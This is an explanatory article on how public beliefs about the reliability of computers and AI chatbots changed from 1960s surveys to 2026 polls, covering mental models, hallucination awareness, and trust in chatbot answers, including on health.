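# How public beliefs about the reliability of computers and AI changed from the 2000s to the chatbot era

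## The three beliefs, and what people thought of computers before 2000

Public beliefs about the reliability of computers are what people without technical training think a computer does and how far they think it should be trusted. Social scientists have recorded such beliefs since at least 1963, when few Americans had ever seen a computer. These beliefs have mattered more in practice since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people began asking everyday questions of a chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary conversation.

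Three beliefs recur in this history. The infallibility belief is that a machine's output is correct unless a person made a mistake. The literal-obedience belief is that a machine does exactly, and only, what someone programmed or told it to do. The rebellion belief is that machines may come to act against human control.

A person can believe that computers are infallible, that they do exactly what they are told, and that they will one day rebel, all without obvious contradiction. The first two beliefs support each other, because if a machine only follows orders, a wrong answer must be the fault of whoever gave them. The third seems to conflict with both, since a machine that only follows orders cannot revolt. But someone might trust the bank's computer today and fear a cleverer one in thirty years. Someone else might think exact obedience is itself the danger, because a machine will carry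 out a badly worded order to the end. And many people have never checked whether their beliefs about computers are consistent.

### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system operates. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Research Council report from the 1980s, someone who has a model of a system can "run" it by imagining an action and predicting what would happen. Many users get by without one. On a mainframe system at Michigan, for example, many people printed their files by memorising two nearly meaningless strings of characters. They could use the machine but had little basis for predicting what it would do with anything new. The report also says that one person can have several models of the same system. Someone who designed a system and later used it might keep two partly separate understandings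 of it.

A folk theory is an informal explanation of a system, based on experience, analogy and hearsay. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that researchers and policymakers have folk theories too, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person giving it. Some folk theories begin as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for instance, was originally shorthand for a broad critique of very large language systems and their social harms, and became a folk theory when people reused it as a complete account of what such systems are.

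Most of the historical evidence is survey answers, which are weak evidence of either. Someone can agree that computers do not make mistakes without having any idea why that might be so.

### Why two of the beliefs suited older machines

A conventional program is a list of rules that a person wrote. Given the same input and the same starting state, it does the same thing every time. Circuits do fail occasionally, but so rarely that someone investigating a wrong electricity bill in 1975 would have done well to start with the clerk who typed in the meter reading, then look at the programmer who wrote the billing rule. People in computing called this "garbage in, garbage out." The infallibility and literal-obedience beliefs were therefore decent approximations, as long as they were taken to mean only that computers carried out their instructions correctly. Customers had no reason to care about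 this distinction, since instructions that didn't suit the problem could still produce a wrong bill.

In July 1966, Burton Squires was already questioning the common remark that computers can do only what they are told to do. In comments reproduced in infosec-history's *the computer and invasion of privacy 7* (2020), Squires called it essentially true but "practically false", like saying that a car cannot take you anywhere you could not walk. Squires gave the example of programs that learn by trying random operations, evaluating the results and modifying themselves. After a short time, even the programmer may be unable to predict what such a program will do, so the remark stops being useful. Squires did not conclude that the machine had a will of its own, since it learned because a programmer had written it to, following a particular theory of learning.

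That objection applied to a few experimental programs in 1966, and it now applies to every large language model, the kind of system on which current chatbots run. Lin describes the process roughly as follows. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. They then adjust the same numbers by training the model on sample instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which answers are better. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a separate procedure picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can produce different answers, depending on how that procedure picks.

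Suppose someone asks when a minor poet died. If a conventional database does not hold the year, the program returns "no record". A language model working from its training alone has no such entry to look up. Several years may be plausible continuations of the sentence, and if the poet seldom came up in the training text, a wrong year can be about as probable as the right one. The sentence is equally fluent either way. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The same uncertainty applies to instructions. A request for an answer of at most fifty words enters the model as more text, which makes short answers more likely, but the model contains no written rule that enforces the limit.

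The old beliefs only partly fit this case. The computer still performs its multiplications exactly as the code specifies, so in the 1975 sense it has made no error. But the date is wrong, and the mistake can't be traced to a person, because no clerk mistyped the date and no programmer wrote a faulty rule about poets.

It would be a mistake to replace these beliefs with the slogan that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", which Lin counts among the six misconceptions. The slogan describes how developers train the underlying model but leaves out the product they build around it, which may search for documents, run other programs and feed the results back into the model before it answers. How often a chatbot is right therefore depends on the whole setup. Lin reports from user studies that some people take every answer for a search result, and they cannot easily tell which setup produced it.

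The rebellion belief is harder to test against either kind of machine because it is largely a forecast, and no number of correct or incorrect bills could settle it.

### What people told interviewers

In May 1963, interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, described the results in the trade magazine Datamation's December 1966 issue on the social implications of information processing, and gave a fuller account in a 1970 academic paper. Most respondents knew computers only from newspapers and television. They found computers "amazing" and "fantastic", and understood fairly well that a computer was a general tool for solving problems.

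Lee also listed what the public got wrong, including the belief that computers are infallible. People knew that computers calculate accurately and inferred that they must be right about larger problems too. By Lee's account, few understood what programmers contributed or had grasped "garbage in, garbage out". Belief in infallibility often accompanies the belief that computers do exactly what they are told, but Lee's public apparently thought the computer was right without having the engineer's reason, which is that it does what a competent person told it to do. Lee conceded that the computer industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged some of these misconceptions.

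Lee's respondents held two views of the computer, a finding that later researchers took up. The dominant view was of a beneficial tool. The other was an uneasy view of the computer as an awesome thinking machine, a kind of autonomous superbrain. The two views were independent, so a person's enthusiasm for the tool revealed little about how uneasy that person felt about the thinking machine. Lee found that the unease came less from fear of losing jobs than from the idea that a machine might do something people had thought only humans could do.

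The unease was lower among people who had some acquaintance with computing, and nearly absent among those who worked with the machines directly. This pattern suggested that the unease would fade as computers spread, but Lee, writing in Datamation, was not sure. Lee's reason, which is still relevant, was that nobody could tell how non-technical people would react to adaptive programs that also held a conversation. The 1966 article is seriously limited as a baseline because it describes its findings in words and gives no percentages.

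For percentages from a proper sample, the best early source is Canadian. In June 1971 interviewers visited 1,030 homes for a government study, the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972). The researchers drew a modified probability sample, in which every household had a known chance of selection, and put the margin of error at about three percentage points. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, among them these:

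| Statement about computers | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They are extremely accurate and exact | 45% | 45% |
| They can cause serious errors by ignoring human factors | 69% | 19% |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| They can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% |

A public in awe of computers would not be expected to split evenly on their accuracy. The split surprised the researchers too, since 64% of respondents reported no trouble with computer errors in their own or their family's bills, subscriptions or credit. At least some of those who doubted computers' accuracy must therefore have had reasons other than personal or family experience of such errors.

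The table also shows that some people held two beliefs that seem to conflict. In the sample, 45% called computers extremely accurate and 69% thought they could cause serious errors. These add up to 114%, so at least 14% agreed with both. The two beliefs can both be true, because a computer can calculate exactly and still do damage if nobody gave it the relevant facts.

The factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together, also suggests that confidence in computers and fear of them were not two ends of one scale. Accuracy fell into a group with superior decisions and human-like thinking, which the researchers labelled "supermachine". The fear that computers would take over personal lives fell into a different group, along with unemployment and people becoming numbers. The pattern was loose, though, since all seven groups together accounted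 for only 53% of the variation in the answers. The researchers attributed this partly to sampling error and partly to public confusion about computers. It is also unclear how many of the 28% who expected computers to take over personal lives were thinking of a rebellion. Some may have meant only that they would come to depend on computers for everything.

Before the survey, the Social Survey Research Centre held small group discussions and interviews. In Montreal, some participants expressed something close to what psychologists now call the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that something is accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it. The researchers thought the computer's impersonal image let people forget the programmer they could not see. Some of the same participants also spoke of a fear of robots taking over. The groups were far too small to show how common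 either idea was.

The clearest early statement of the infallibility belief comes from a survey by the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Creative Computing, 1976) reported the answers of 843 people in the United States and Germany, collected between February and July 1975. Respondents rated the statement that programmers and operators make mistakes, "but computers are, for the most part, error free" (Creative Computing, *Computers and Society Questionnaire*, 1976). Among adults, 67% agreed, as did 72% of young people. Only about one in ten in either group thought that computers make mistakes at least 10% of the time.

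The magazine then printed "true" as the correct answer to the statement that computers are mostly error free, and regretted that a third of the public was wrong or did not know. Agreeing with the statement would now look like a sign of misplaced trust, but in 1975 it was the right answer in a test of computer knowledge, and a reasonable one for the machines of the day.

These figures deserve less weight than the Canadian ones. Ahl did not describe any random selection, and about a third of the respondents had training or experience in computing, far more than in the general population. The published account also contradicts itself about the respondents' ages. The text says young people made up 36% of the total, but the table lists 543 young people and 300 adults, which would make the adults 36%. Perhaps someone swapped the labels. About seven in ten respondents agreed whichever version is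 right, but any comparison between the age groups is unreliable.

The statement joins two claims, so a respondent who agreed may have been thinking mainly of careless operators or mainly of reliable machines. Neither this questionnaire nor the Canadian one included a statement that computers do only what people tell them. The closest is Creative Computing's "a tool just like a hammer or lathe", which 73% of adults agreed with. Of the three beliefs, literal obedience has the least evidence in the early surveys, possibly because the people who wrote the questions took it for granted.

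Twenty years after Lee's interviews, the Australian researcher Morrison repeated the study with students at the University of New England in New South Wales. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) reported much concern about computers destroying jobs, dehumanising people and controlling their lives, and suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study. According to Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), the evidence for a change came from a factor analysis. A negative group of answers, which included fears about the reliability of computers, had replaced the "beneficial tool" group as the one that explained the most variation.

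This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The group of answers that explains the most variation is the one on which respondents differ most, and this can be true of distrust even when most of them reject the fears in question. In April 1984, Noble and O'Connor surveyed users of the new computer catalogue at the same university's library, using some of Lee's statements, and distrust was again the largest factor. One of the statements behind it was that computers have minds of their own which the user is powerless to alter. Its average score was 5.7, well towards the disagreeing end of the scale, while the uncontroversial statement that computers were important to the space programme averaged 1.8. The library users differed most on distrust, even though the typical user did not think the computer had a mind of its own.

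### Trust, reliance and the evidence for a shift

The library study also shows the difference between trust, an attitude towards a system, and reliance, which is acting on its output. Noble and O'Connor found that distrust of computers was widespread among their respondents, yet 96% of them accepted the catalogue. The more distrustful users said they were somewhat less likely to use it in future, but their answers were still close to the "likely" end of the scale.

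Reliance is a problem only when the output is wrong, and accepting wrong output is called overreliance. Calibration is the match between how confident people are in an output and how often it is correct. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about ninety of them are right. High confidence in a machine can therefore be well calibrated, as it mostly was for arithmetic in 1975. A belief can become mistaken without anyone changing their mind if they apply it to a different kind of machine, as when a person who learned from pocket calculators that machines get things right expects the same of a chatbot. Psychologists call one strong version of this expectation the perfect automation schema, in which automation either works flawlessly or is broken.

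Showing that public opinion has changed requires asking comparable samples the same question, in the same words, at two different dates. Early comparisons often fell short of this. Creative Computing reported "a rather positive shift" because 37% of the adults in its survey agreed that computers dehumanise society, against 54% in a 1971 survey by Time magazine and a federation of computing societies. But *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) says that the 1971 figure came from a national sample. A third of Creative Computing's respondents knew computing, which could easily produce a gap of that size with no change in public opinion. Morrison compared students at one Australian university with a cross-section of Americans, and treated Lee's results as showing opinion in 1970, although the interviews dated from 1963.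 The Canadian researchers were more careful, calling their results "frozen in time" and saying that nobody should use them to identify trends.

Evidence is also needed of whether people check an answer, act on it, or go back to a system after it has failed them. None of the surveys from before 2000 recorded any of this behaviour. Even the library study, in which people answered questions at the catalogue terminal, relied on what they said they would do.

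Even when surveys repeat a question word for word, the answers may not be comparable, because the meaning of "computer" has changed. In 1963 it meant a machine that most respondents had never seen. By 1984 it could mean a library terminal, and it now covers phones and chatbots. In 1975, 67% of adults agreed that computers are for the most part error free. If the same share agreed today, researchers would still need to know which machines they had in mind before comparing the two results.

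## Surveys on what AI is and how it works

Since 2012, pollsters have asked people more directly which machines they have in mind, first using the word "robot" and later "AI". One survey also asked Americans how they thought a chatbot arrived at its answers. That question comes closer to measuring people's mental models than any in the surveys of the 1960s and 1970s.

### What comes to mind

*Public Attitudes towards Robots* (TNS Opinion & Social, 2012) found that Europeans were more likely to picture a robot as an instrument-like machine than as a human-like one. The survey was part of Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular series of opinion polls. In February and March 2012, interviewers questioned 26,751 people in their homes across the 27 countries then in the European Union.

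Few of them can have got this picture from using a robot, since only 12% had ever used one, at home or at work, according to *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), a summary on the robotics news site Robohub. The interview may have supplied part of the picture. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, report that interviewers began by reading out a definition of a robot as a machine that can help people in everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction", with the examples of a factory helper, a robot cleaner and a search and rescue machine. Hearing these examples may have made people less likely to think of a humanoid robot from a film.

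A free-association task avoids this problem because it gives people a single word and records whatever they come up with. Brondi et al. (2021) used the word "robot". Participants differed in whether they thought of robots as distant or as part of everyday life, as an ideal or as a material thing, and whether they grouped them with information technology or with electrical and mechanical devices. That last difference could affect how far people trust a robot, since most people expect different things of a laptop and a washing machine. Those who saw robots as concrete objects in everyday life tended to have more positive attitudes.

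For AI, the best evidence of this kind is from the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind. Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories:

| First type of AI that came to mind | Share of US adults |
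|---|---|
| Chatbots, in general or by brand | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet or technology in general | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |

Another 16% gave answers that fitted none of the categories, and 8% gave no answer. Fewer than one in 200 thought first of driverless cars. Chatbots were by far the most common answer, but only about three in ten people gave it, so people who are polled on whether they trust "AI" are still judging several different things.

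The 8% for robots and science fiction, which included films such as *The Terminator*, underestimates how many people associate AI with robots. It counts only those who thought of robots first, and people asked about a "type" of AI are more likely to name a product than describe a scene from a film. In the 2019 British study *Scary Robots*, 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots.

These surveys cannot show how far people's idea of AI moved from factory machines in 2012 to robots in 2019 and chatbots in 2026. Some change of this sort must have happened, since nobody could have named ChatGPT in 2012. But the Europeans were responding to images and the word "robot", while the Americans were responding to "AI" without images. The fall from 25% to 8% does not measure the change either, because the country and the question both changed. Pew first asked its question in 2026, so there will be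 no trend to report until someone asks it again.

### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. They weighted the responses to match the national population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. They mostly analyzed attitudes to AI, but they released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used it to examine what the respondents knew.

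Nearly everyone knew what chatbots are for. When asked what these tools mainly do, 86% chose writing and answering questions in text, and only 5% thought they control robots. Far fewer knew how chatbots do it:

| Question | Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did the AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (counted as correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
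| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is it doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned (counted as correct) | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a person in the background writes | 6% |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up (counted as correct) | 51% |
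| | The AI creates images in its mind | 21% |
| | Too many questions have overwhelmed the AI | 18% |

The database answer, the most popular account of how a chatbot responds, fits well with the belief that computers are infallible. A person who pictures a database would expect a chatbot to answer only if it has the fact on file, and would blame a wrong answer on whoever entered the data. If the chatbot gave them the wrong year for the minor poet's death, they would take the fact that it gave a year at all as a sign that it had one on record.

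The script answer instead fits the literal-obedience belief. If people at the company wrote every response in advance, the chatbot can say only what they approved, so a false or offensive answer must be deliberate or careless. The 33% who thought programmers wrote rules for writing had a similar view of the training. They would presumably expect a programmer to be able to find and correct the faulty rule, as with a billing program in 1975. The early surveys contained almost nothing about literal obedience, so these two figures are among the first measures of how many people believe something like it.

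The survey measured how people picture chatbots working, so their beliefs about reliability can only be inferred. Someone can picture a database and still think it is full of errors, as credit reports can be. Mishra suggests that the database picture may lead people to trust chatbots too much, which is plausible, but does not compare the trust of people who chose that answer with the trust of those who did not.

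It is also unclear how many respondents had any idea of how a chatbot works before the survey offered them one. The four answers about how a chatbot responds add up to 100%, which suggests that nobody could choose "don't know". If everyone had picked at random, each answer would have received about 25%. The correct answer received 28%, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. But the other choices were clearly not random, since 45% chose the database and only 6% chose the hidden human. The database explanation therefore appeals to people, even if many of them had never thought about the question before the survey.

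Regular chatbot users answered almost the same way as the whole sample. Among them, 27% gave the correct answer about how a chatbot responds and 44% chose the database. People can learn from daily use what a chatbot is good for without learning where its answers come from, much as the mainframe users at Michigan printed their files with strings of characters they did not understand.

Frequent users and college graduates did do better on the question about how the AI learned to write. But knowing how it was trained doesn't seem to be enough to understand how it responds. Since 39% gave the correct answer about training and only 28% about responding, at least 11% of the sample knew that the AI had learned from huge amounts of text but did not think it was predicting words. Some of them may have assumed that it stores the text and looks it up later, which would be a sensible guess for anyone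 whose idea of computer memory comes from files and folders.

Older respondents tended to answer that programmers wrote rules, while the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly. Perhaps older people were applying what they had learned about earlier computers. But they also have less experience of chatbots. In Pew's survey, 23% of people aged 65 and over used them, compared with 66% of those under 30. A single survey cannot separate these two explanations.

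### Are the wrong answers really wrong?

Counting "guessing the next words" as the only correct answer is a little harsh, because by 2025 many chatbots could search the web before answering. A chatbot that searched for yesterday's football results, for example, was looking something up. The survey had no option for a system that finds relevant pages and then composes an answer from them, although this would have been the best description of how such chatbots answered many questions.

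Lin gives examples of how much this can matter. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the online services of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In another test, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 retrieved material improved its factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. A person who said that GeneGPT looks up answers in a database would be closer to the truth about why it works than one who said only that it guesses words.

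The word "exact" is the least accurate part of the database answer, because the model still composes the answer itself after a search. Errors can come from a poor source or from the model misreporting a good one. People who think the model only looks up answers have no reason to expect misreporting, so they may assume that a page linked beside an answer supports it.

The idea that a model looks up its answers in a database is partly true even without a search, because models can reproduce some famous passages and standard phrases word for word. But according to Lin, most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources, and it is a mistake to treat the model as a giant lookup table.

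Companies and pollsters also encourage people to think of chatbots as a way of looking things up. In its 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose. It also found that 60% read the AI summaries that appear above the list of pages in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reported that 60% had used AI to "look up the answer to a question". Imagining the Digital Future (2025), an American research project, asked 239 users of language models whether they used them to find facts quickly, "like a search engine", and 68% said they did.

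The belief that chatbots follow a script is also partly true. Many older customer-service chatbots chose from prepared replies, and these were the first chatbots most people used. In a 2023 Northeastern University survey of 1,001 US adults, 77% had dealt with AI chatbots for customer service or other purposes, but only 31% had used ChatGPT, Google's Bard or another program that generates text. So at least 46% had dealt with a chatbot but had never used one of the new text generators. People in that group who said in 2025 that chatbots follow a script may have been accurately describing the only chatbots they knew.

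Companies sometimes override a language model with fixed rules. Lin describes the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in which filters outside the model monitor the conversation and can interrupt or replace an answer on a politically sensitive subject. These filters follow their rules literally, but the model's own tendency to refuse such questions comes from training and can't be removed by deleting a line of instructions.

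The 23% who thought people typed in answers to millions of questions were also partly right, since developers use sample questions with good answers later in training. But the model does not store those answers to retrieve them later.

This makes it hard to say how many of the 45% were mistaken. Some had probably seen their chatbot cite websites and chose the closest option. But 42% of the whole sample had never used a chatbot, so many respondents can't have been answering from experience. A better survey question would be what happens when a chatbot has no source for an answer, because that is when thinking of it as a database misleads people.

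### Knowing that chatbots make things up

Some of the 49% who did not pick the right meaning of "hallucination" knew that AI makes mistakes. The question tested knowledge of an odd piece of jargon, though Mishra reads the result as half the public not knowing that AI can make things up. A person who has caught ChatGPT inventing a restaurant might never have heard the word. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), inaccurate information was among the main reasons Americans gave, in their own words, for considering AI unsafe. Gottfried and colleagues likewise found that most people who do not use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as part of the reason. The 51% could also overstate how many people knew the term, because some will have guessed correctly.

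The 18% who thought hallucination meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI were treating a false answer as a breakdown under load, like a website crashing when tickets go on sale. On that view, a chatbot that is running smoothly should not give false answers. In fact, a language model makes things up by the same process that produces its correct answers. The 21% who thought the AI was creating images in its mind were taking "hallucination" literally, as something that happens in a mind.

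Mishra was surprised that people who did not use chatbots knew the term more often (52%) than people who did (49%). With a sample of this size, a three-point gap is too small to need explaining. It is safer to conclude that using chatbots made no detectable difference to whether people knew the term.

People's own estimates of their knowledge are much higher. In Northeastern's 2023 survey, 68% agreed that, based on media reports, they understood how AI works, though only 17% agreed strongly. Fewer people, 30%, agreed with the more specific statement that they knew the sources of the data used to build and train AI. The 68% is far above the 28% who chose the correct answer in the Searchlight survey, which is consistent with people overestimating what they know, but the surveys were two years apart and questioned different people. Showing overconfidence would require asking the same respondents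 how well they understand a chatbot and then testing them.

A few surveys have asked whether AI has something like a mind. This matters for the belief that AI will rebel, because a machine without aims of its own would have no reason to. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that in September 2025, 37% of respondents thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it did not and 16% were unsure. Only 353 people answered, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance. The word "intentions" is also vague, and someone who says yes may mean only that the assistant seems to be trying to help.

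### Which comparisons over time hold up

The most reliable trend in these surveys is in how much people like robots. Eurobarometer interviewers asked the same questions of new representative samples in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel analysed the answers of 80,396 people in the same 27 countries, and checked that the questions on people's general view of robots worked similarly across countries and years. On a scale from 0 to 9, that general view fell slightly, from 6.20 in 2012 to 5.79 in 2017. Comfort with having a robot's help at work fell further, from 5.09 to 4.17, and almost all of the fall came after 2014. But people became slightly more comfortable with the idea of a robot performing surgery on them, so they had not lost faith in machines generally. These results don't show whether Europeans had changed their minds about what a robot is or how it works.

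In Pew surveys that used the same wording throughout, the share of US adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. The 2026 figure, 48%, is not strictly comparable because Pew dropped a sentence that had explained what AI was. These figures also don't measure how well people understand AI.

Pew's figures for chatbot use, which rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, also come from different questions. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and it asked whether they had ever used one. The increase is probably still real, because counting anyone who had tried a chatbot even once should, if anything, have made the 2024 figure higher.

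Comparisons that go further back are much weaker. In the Canadian survey of 1971, 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can. The gap between that figure and Verasight's 37% is weak evidence that belief in machine minds has grown, because having intentions is a different and possibly weaker claim than thinking like a human. The two surveys also differ in country, sampling and the machine in question. There is no earlier figure for the database picture. Researchers in the 1970s asked people whether computers were accurate, not how they thought a computer found its answers, so nobody knows whether people carried this picture over from older machines or formed it after chatbots appeared.

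## Surveys on whether machine answers can be believed

Survey researchers asked whether computers were accurate in the 1970s, when the computers most people dealt with did sums and printed bills. Pollsters asked a similar question in the 2000s about search engines, which people used to look up facts, and in 2023 about chatbots. Far fewer people said they trusted chatbots than had said they trusted search engines. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in trust, and part comes from whom the pollsters asked and which answers they offered.

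### Search engines from 2004 to 2012

*Search Engine Users* (Fallows, 2005), based on Pew's telephone survey of 2,200 US adults in May and June 2004, reported that 68% of those who used search engines called them "a fair and unbiased source of information", while 19% said they were not. *Search Engine Use 2012* (Pew Research Center, 2012) repeated the question and found 66% and 20%, a difference well within the margin of error. Opinion held steady even though the share of searchers who searched at least once a day rose from 35% to 54% over the same period.

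In 2012 Pew asked search engine users how much of the information they found in searches was "accurate or trustworthy". Of those asked, 28% said all or almost all, 45% said most, 22% said some, and 3% said very little or none.

The 73% who were satisfied did not necessarily trust the search engine. In 2012, a search engine mainly returned a list of pages that other people had written, and the user chose which to open. Someone who always clicked on the hospital's website could say that most of what they found was accurate without believing that the search engine had checked any of it. The question about fairness is closer to a judgement of the search engine itself, and agreeing that search engines are fair looks a lot like the machine heuristic. But the question is only about bias, and an unbiased source can still be wrong.

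Some of the trust in search engines' fairness depended on people not knowing how the results got there. In 2004, 62% of searchers were unaware that companies paid for some of the results, and 45% said they would stop using search engines if they thought the engines were unclear about paid results. Among people who searched every day, 64% called search engines fair, compared with 71% of those who searched less often.

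People also kept trusting search engines after getting bad results. According to Pew Research Center, 41% of searchers in 2012 had got contradictory results and could not tell which were correct, and 34% had found that critical information was missing. Even so, 55% thought the quality of the information was improving, and only 4% thought it was getting worse. People with a perfect automation schema, who expect machines not to make mistakes, would have stopped trusting search engines after one bad failure. Perhaps searchers blamed the web pages instead of the search engine.

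### The first polls on chatbots

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, 68% of US adults had little or no trust in products like it to provide accurate information, and 30% had a good amount or a great deal. The source is Marist Poll's *AI Platform ChatGPT Known to Nearly Four in Ten*, a survey of 1,327 people. But 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about ChatGPT, and only 15% had an account. Among account holders, 30% were distrustful, which implies about 75% among everyone else. The sample included only around 200 account holders, all early adopters, so their figure is imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance.

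Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*, from about the same time, reported that nearly one in three adults trusted AI-powered search to provide factual results. More people favored ordinary search engines than AI-powered ones for accurate information. Chirag Shah, who studies information seeking at the University of Washington, gave the firm a good reason for that preference. A list of links lets people compare sources and check what they find, whereas AI-powered search presented a single answer that looked definitive.

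UChicago Harris/AP-NORC (2023), a joint poll by the University of Chicago's public policy school and a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found in October 2023 that only 5% of adults were extremely or very confident that information from chatbots was "reliable and factual", while another 33% were somewhat confident. Most of the apparent fall in trust since the Marist poll is probably due to the answer options. Marist offered two trusting answers and two distrustful ones, so people with lukewarm views had to pick a side, whereas AP-NORC gave them a middle option. The distrustful shares, 68% for Marist and 61% for AP-NORC, are much closer together than the trusting ones.

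AP-NORC polled another 1,019 adults in July and August 2024 for USAFacts, an organisation that publishes government data, and released the results that September. *State of the Facts 2024* is the source of a much-repeated finding, that only 8% of Americans think chatbot results are always or often based on facts. The poll asked about seven other things as well, and USAFacts' *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) gives the answers for each:

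| How often is it based on factual information? | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris's campaign messages | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Donald Trump's campaign messages | 18% | 24% | 57% |
| Voting choices made by Americans | 18% | 48% | 32% |
| Reporting from the media | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Results from AI-assisted search engines | 12% | 42% | 45% |
| Debates between political candidates | 11% | 47% | 40% |
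| Decisions made by policymakers | 10% | 51% | 37% |
| Results produced by AI chat programs | 8% | 38% | 51% |

The 8% looks less dramatic beside the figures for other sources. Respondents were skeptical of information of every kind, and the two-point gap between chatbots and policymakers is too small to be meaningful. Chatbots stand out in the last column, where 51% said "rarely or never", compared with 37% for policymakers and 35% for the media. Much of the survey was about the coming presidential election, which may have led people to think of political questions, one of the subjects on which they trust chatbots least.

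The poll also repeated the October 2023 question about confidence, with slightly different wording. The share who were extremely or very confident was again 5%, and the share who were not confident went from 61% to 64%, which is within the margin of error. As far as these polls can show, general distrust of chatbots was fairly stable in the first two years.

Trust in chatbots varied far more by subject. In a June 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 54% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in chatbots to provide reliable information about practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, 48% about technology, 29% about health and 19% about politics. Whether a poll finds that most Americans trust chatbots therefore depends on the subject it asks about.

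### Health answers in 2026

The newest polls are most detailed on health, the subject where a wrong answer is most likely to hurt someone. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, published in April 2026, reports on an October 2025 survey of 5,111 US adults, 22% of whom got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Among people who used chatbots for this purpose, 48% rated the information as highly convenient to get and 41% as very easy to understand, but only 18% called it highly accurate. By comparison, 65% of those who got information from doctors and other health care providers called it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites and 7% of those who used social media.

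Slightly more chatbot users, 23%, said the information was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Most of the remaining 59% presumably thought it was somewhat accurate.

A second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, asked about helpfulness instead. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and the remaining 5% did not find it helpful. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 34% is not comparable with the 22% in the first survey, because the first survey asked how often people got health information from chatbots and the second counted anyone who gave at least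 one of the eight reasons.

Polls seem to disagree about how much people who use AI for health information trust it. In a KFF (2026) survey of 1,343 adults in February and March, 69% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In a Gallup poll described by PBS, only about a third of recent users said they strongly or somewhat trusted the accuracy of such information. The two polls differ in their samples and wording, and may also differ in how they treated people with no firm opinion. KFF's result is compatible with Pew's, because someone who thinks an answer is somewhat accurate could report a "fair amount" of trust in it without calling it highly accurate.

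### Why people use answers they say they distrust

Polls of the general public combine users and non-users of AI, whose opinions of it differ widely. In KFF's March survey, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Since 29% of adults were users, the overall figure works out to about 33%, which hides the gap between the two groups.

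The average can also change without anyone changing their mind. If half of all adults became users and trust within each group stayed the same, the overall figure would rise to about 44%. In practice, the new users would probably be more doubtful than early users and would lower the figure for users.

Pew found in 2025 that 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, against 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. It is unclear whether using chatbots makes people trust them. People may come to trust chatbots because the answers turn out well, or those who already trust them may use them more often. In 2004, daily search engine users were slightly less trusting of search engines than less frequent users, though the question then was about fairness. By that time 84% of internet users had used a search engine, so using one no longer required much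 trust.

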